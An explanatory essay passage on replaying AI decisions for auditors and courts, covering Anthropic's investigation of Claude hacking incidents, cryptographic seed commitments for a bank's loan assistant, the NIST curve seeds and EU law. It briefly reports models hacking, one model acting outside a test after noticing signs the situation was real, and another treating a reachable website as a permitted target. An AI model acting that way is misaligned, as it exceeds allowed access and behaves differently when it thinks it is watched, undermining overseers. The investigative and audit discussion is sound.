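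Anthropic has also asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents. The agreement, announced in September, runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to staff and to transcripts beyond those of the incidents. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry into such an incident should ask whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and could take months. METR appears to have published no findings on the Claude incidents by early December 2026. Its November report on Anthropic covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the hacking inquiry.

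### How much came from repetition

Investigators learned very little from exact repetition. The recomputed activations were their weakest evidence, and a bit-for-bit re-run of any incident would have reproduced the transcript they already had.

Repetition with fresh randomness was more useful, because it could separate typical behaviour from chance. It overturned the July reading of the research model's decision to stop, without requiring any edits. It also provided the baselines needed to interpret the other experiments. For example, Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 45 percent of continuations after seeing signs that the situation was real, but it did so equally often without them.

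Anthropic learned nearly everything it did about causes by changing a tool result, an instruction, the amount of context or the training. But the investigators first had to know what to change. They tested permission on Opus 4.7 because they had read in the transcript that its reasoning kept treating a reachable website as a permitted target.

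## What replay proves to auditors, courts and people affected by a decision

Anthropic's investigators worked from their own company's records. An auditor, a judge or a refused loan applicant has to rely on the bank's records, and the bank may have reasons to make its conduct look better than it was.

These people also want different things from the record. An auditor may want proof that the bank followed its stated procedure. The applicant wants reasons she can dispute. A court hearing a discrimination claim wants evidence about whether the procedure is fair. Replay can prove that the bank followed its procedure, provided the bank takes some precautions before the decision. It does not supply reasons or show that the procedure is fair, although it makes both easier to check.

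### Showing that the bank followed its own rules

*Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll and colleagues, 2016) uses the term procedural regularity for decisions that follow a rule announced in advance and applied the same way in every case. In the loan case, the rule is the model's weights, the prompt, the settings, the sampling software and whatever the bank does with the answer.

To check one refusal, an auditor re-runs the assistant from the record and compares the results. A matching word is weak evidence, because the assistant has only three to choose from and a different model might well pick the same one, so the auditor should also compare the probabilities. If they match the recorded 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 to several decimal places, the record almost certainly came from the announced model. This check requires the bank to run the assistant in a deterministic mode, which now slows it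 only modestly.

The public does not need to see the weights. Kroll and colleagues argue that partial transparency is often enough, because cryptography can tie what an organisation discloses to what it keeps secret. A hash function turns any file into a short string, called its fingerprint, and if the function is good, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint. The bank can publish the fingerprint of its weights in January and show the weights only to the auditor in June. If the fingerprints match, the bank has not changed the file since January.

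### Trying seeds until one gives the right answer

A perfect replay can still hide a dishonest decision. Suppose an employee wants the bank to refuse a particular applicant, whose application gives "decline" a probability of 0.15. The employee runs the assistant with ten different seeds. The chance that at least one run ends in "decline" is

1 - 0.85^10 ≈ 0.80

The employee keeps that run, saves its seed and deletes the others. An auditor who re-runs it will get the same probabilities, draw and word. Approving a friend is even easier, since trying three seeds gives a 91 percent chance of at least one "approve".

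Statistics might expose this if the bank did it often. Among 1,000 applications like this one, an auditor would expect about 150 refusals, with a standard deviation of about 11. But if the bank cheated only 20 of those applicants, trying seeds until each was refused, it would add about 17 refusals, an increase that could be due to chance.

The remedy is to fix the seed before anyone can know what answer it will give. A short article published by the London School of Economics (LSE) explains that cryptography allows random choices that can be reproduced later but that the software's operators could not have predicted. The bank could arrange this as follows:

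1. Before it accepts applications, the bank picks a long secret number and publishes its fingerprint.
2. The applicant sends a number of her own along with her application.
3. The bank's software hashes the two numbers together and uses the result as the seed.
4. If she complains, the bank gives the secret number to an auditor, who checks it against the published fingerprint, recalculates the seed and re-runs the assistant.

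Neither party could choose the seed, because the bank committed to its number before it saw hers, and she chose hers without knowing the bank's. The secret has to be long because a computer can quickly try every short one. An ordinary 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so anyone could hash them all and find the one that matches the published fingerprint.

Committing to the seed stops the employee from trying different seeds, but not from changing the prompt. Adding a space or rewording an instruction would shift the probabilities slightly, and the employee could keep making changes until the fixed draw gave the desired word. The bank therefore has to commit to the prompt and settings too. It also needs a log that shows exactly one run for each application, or the employee could enter the same application several times. Setting the temperature to zero would remove the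 random draw, but the employee could still try different prompts.

### The seeds behind a cryptographic standard

People get little reassurance from a calculation they can repeat if they don't know where its seed came from, as a long dispute in cryptography shows. Many secure internet connections depend on elliptic curves, which are equations that computers use to create and check digital signatures. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of these curves. Each came with a 20-byte seed, and anyone could run the seed through the SHA-1 hash function to confirm that it produced the curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

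The worry was the same as with the loan. If the NSA knew of a weakness that affected some curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a vulnerable curve, then published that seed. In 2017, the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how someone with 70 bits of freedom, or about 10²¹ seeds to choose from, might have targeted a hypothetical class of weak curves (Valsorda, 2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*). Most practitioners were not seriously worried, since decades of research had found no such weakness, but the suspicion never went away. When offering a reward for the answer in 2023, Valsorda noted that the standard's method was supposed to generate curves "verifiably at random", even though the seed could be any number.

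NSA employee Jerry Solinas had recalled making the seeds by hashing a joke about a pay rise, but nobody found the phrase. In October 2026 an internal Claude model found a different answer in less than half an hour. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), it tested the guess that a programmer in the 1990s would have used an ordinary random number generator by comparing 34 possible combinations with the published seeds. Several seeds had a pattern of zeros typical of one such generator, with a 1 in 5,810 chance of being a coincidence. For the most widely used curves, the model worked out the generator's internal state from the seed and ran the generator backwards to its starting value.

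The program started the generator from the current time on the computer's clock, which in every case was between May 1997 and April 1998. It then took 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed and rejected those that did not give a valid curve. The seed for P-256, one of the most common curves, was the 1,842nd candidate from a run on 16 August 1997. Valsorda rewrote the procedure independently and got the same seeds.

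This means the NSA had far fewer seeds to choose from. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the agency had deliberately picked the starting second, and then any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had about a billion options (30 bits), roughly a trillion times fewer than Bernstein and Lange's technique assumed. The calculation allows for 16 candidates because the NSA passed over about half of the valid seeds, and nobody knows why. Valsorda concludes that the smaller number of choices rules the technique out. Infobae adds that the seed of one other curve is still unexplained, as are the base points of four curves, which are separate values that the standard also fixes.

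Anyone could recompute the curves from their seeds in 2000, and doing so gave the same result in 2026. People are now more confident in the curves because they know how many other seeds the NSA could have tried. The bank has to meet a stricter standard, because a billion seeds are too few to find a rare kind of weak curve, but ten are usually enough to get a loan refused. A bank that took its seeds from the clock could get a different one by running the assistant again a few seconds later.

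### What has to match when an agent runs again

If the bank's assistant is an agent, its procedure includes the tools it calls. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compares repeated runs by their final decision, which tools the agent used, and the order in which it used them. "Replay" here means any repeated run under stated conditions, whether or not it produces the same tokens. In the study's 2,957 runs, agents either investigated suspicious transactions or dealt with faulty financial data, all in invented cases. The models are now old, but the results show how much the three comparisons can differ.

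| Model and task | Same decision | Same tools | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, faulty data | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, suspicious transactions | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, suspicious transactions | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, suspicious transactions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure is the percentage of cases in which every run agreed. The Claude model ran three times on each case and the other two ran eight times, so the rows are not directly comparable. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one label 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. Three runs of that system would all agree in 73 percent of cases, but eight would all agree in only about 43 percent.

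In one faulty-data case, a trade had a negative price. Claude Sonnet 4 decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but it called the tool that refers a case to a human in only one of them. If the bank's rule required a referral, an auditor who compared only the decisions would miss two violations. Other differences in tool use, such as the order of lookups, might not matter. In three of the suspicious-transaction cases, by contrast, GPT-OSS used the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions.

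The study's records also had faults that an auditor might find in a bank's records. The logs listed the Claude models' temperature as zero, although the software never sent them a temperature setting. When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default label, and the logs do not show which labels were defaults. In some cases it also replaced the tools' results with empty lists. Khatchadourian discloses all of this and limits the conclusions accordingly, but anyone re-running the agents from those logs would have started with the wrong settings.

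### Reasons that a person can contest

Even if the bank can prove that it followed its rule exactly, the applicant still does not know why the rule produced a refusal in her case. European law gives her a right to find out, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what she can ask for.

In that case, a mobile phone company in Austria relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. CK asked for what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given it to her. When she tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet owed her. The expert concluded that it had to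 give her, among other things, her personal data, the mathematical formula and the value she had received for each factor. It would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice set a more general standard. CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor "the detailed description of all the steps in automated decision-making" would be concise and intelligible enough. The court added that the company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

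A trace from a replay is a detailed description of all the steps, so the bank could not satisfy the applicant's request by giving her one. The court objected to such a description because people could not understand it, and the right exists to let them challenge the decision. The court did not say that the description explains nothing, so its judgment is consistent with the view that a trace is an explanation, but one that is hard to understand.

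The court also suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats the suggestion and says that people should be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

The bank can get this by editing the application and re-running the assistant. It could then tell the applicant that without the missed payment, her chance of a refusal would have been about 6 percent instead of 15, and her application would have gone to an officer. The bank should arguably also tell her that the assistant chooses its answer partly at random, since that was part of the procedure used. The judgment concerned a credit score and did not deal with sampling. But an applicant who learned that the same application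 would have succeeded 55 percent of the time would have a strong reason to contest the refusal.

Under the judgment, a bank that objects that its model is a trade secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An expert could re-run the model for the court without the applicant receiving the weights.

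### Logging and explanation in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a logging duty and a separate right to explanation. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. The article does not mention seeds, weights or activations, so a bank could probably comply without logging enough to re-run a decision exactly.

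Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets a person significantly and adversely affected by such a decision ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The relevant GDPR rules cover decisions made solely by automated means. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that Article 86 also applies when a person makes the final decision using the system's output. If a loan officer signed the refusal after reading the assistant's answer, the applicant might have to rely on Article 86. Recorded replay would help the bank describe the assistant's role, because it can show when the officer saw the case and what the software displayed.

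The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, and the two articles now have different starting dates.

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An explanation of how an automated decision used the person's data | Already in force |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs in high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into products |
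| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

*Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the later dates. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and postpones only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, so the general date still applies to Article 86. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, also says that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates.

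The right to an explanation has therefore started more than a year before the duty to keep the logs that could support one. The right may also be hard to use until that duty starts. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them have also been postponed, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system yet. Systems already on the market when the postponed rules start will generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launched its loan assistant in 2026 and never significantly changed the design might never have to comply with Article 12.

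Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has issued Guideline E-23 on model risk, which covers AI models and takes effect on 1 May 2027. The regulator expects institutions to manage a model's risks from design to retirement, with stricter controls for riskier models. A bank could use replays as evidence that its records are reliable, but it would still have to show that the model was suitable for its purpose.

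### Whether the procedure is fair

A bank can announce a rule that refuses everyone from one district, apply it every time and replay each refusal exactly. This procedure is regular, but the rule may still be discriminatory. A regular procedure can even treat identical applicants differently if the announced rule includes a random draw.

Kroll and colleagues nevertheless describe procedural regularity as the basis for investigating whether a system discriminates. Suppose an auditor tests the assistant on 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and finds that the average probability of "decline" is the same for both sexes. The result is evidence of how the bank treated its real customers only if the bank used the same assistant for them.

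The auditor can check whether the bank used the model it declared by re-running a random sample of real decisions. If the bank had secretly used another model for 5 percent of its decisions, a sample of 60 would include at least one of those decisions with probability 1 - 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. The auditor has to choose the sample after the bank has committed to its records, and has to compare the model's output probabilities as well as its words.

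Re-running the real decisions cannot show whether the assistant is fair, because a biased model repeats its biases. The test on paired applications might reveal unfairness, but only for the characteristic the auditor chose to change. Unfairness can also come from outside the software. If women in an area earn less for the same work, an assistant that treats equal incomes equally will still refuse women more often. Whether the bank may do that depends on the law and on what alternatives it had, and a court cannot learn either from a replay.

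### A verifiable record and a plausible explanation

Even if nobody can read a trace, replay is valuable because a readable explanation may be false, and without a record nobody can tell. According to the court in Vienna, CK received a false explanation when Dun & Bradstreet told her that she had very good credit, although the assessment the phone company used had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that if this was so, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had arrived at the result that was actually used.

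The danger is greater with language models, which can produce a convincing reason for almost anything. If the bank asks its assistant why it refused the loan, the assistant might write that the applicant's income was too low. She might then spend a year earning more, apply again and be refused again because of the missed payment. Anthropic's first account of the Claude incidents made a similar mistake by relying on the models' stated beliefs. With a full record, an investigator can show that the reason is false by replaying the decision with a higher income and finding that "decline" stays at 0.15.

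A record also stays useful for longer than an explanation. Investigators can return to it years later with better tools, as Claude did with seeds published in 2000, but they cannot reconstruct a computation from a letter that summarises it. The record is therefore more useful to an auditor, but the applicant, who may have only a few weeks to appeal, needs a reason she can understand. The auditor can help her by checking the bank's reasons, for example by taking a random sample of refusal letters, changing the fact the bank cites in each one, and counting how often the probability of refusal falls.
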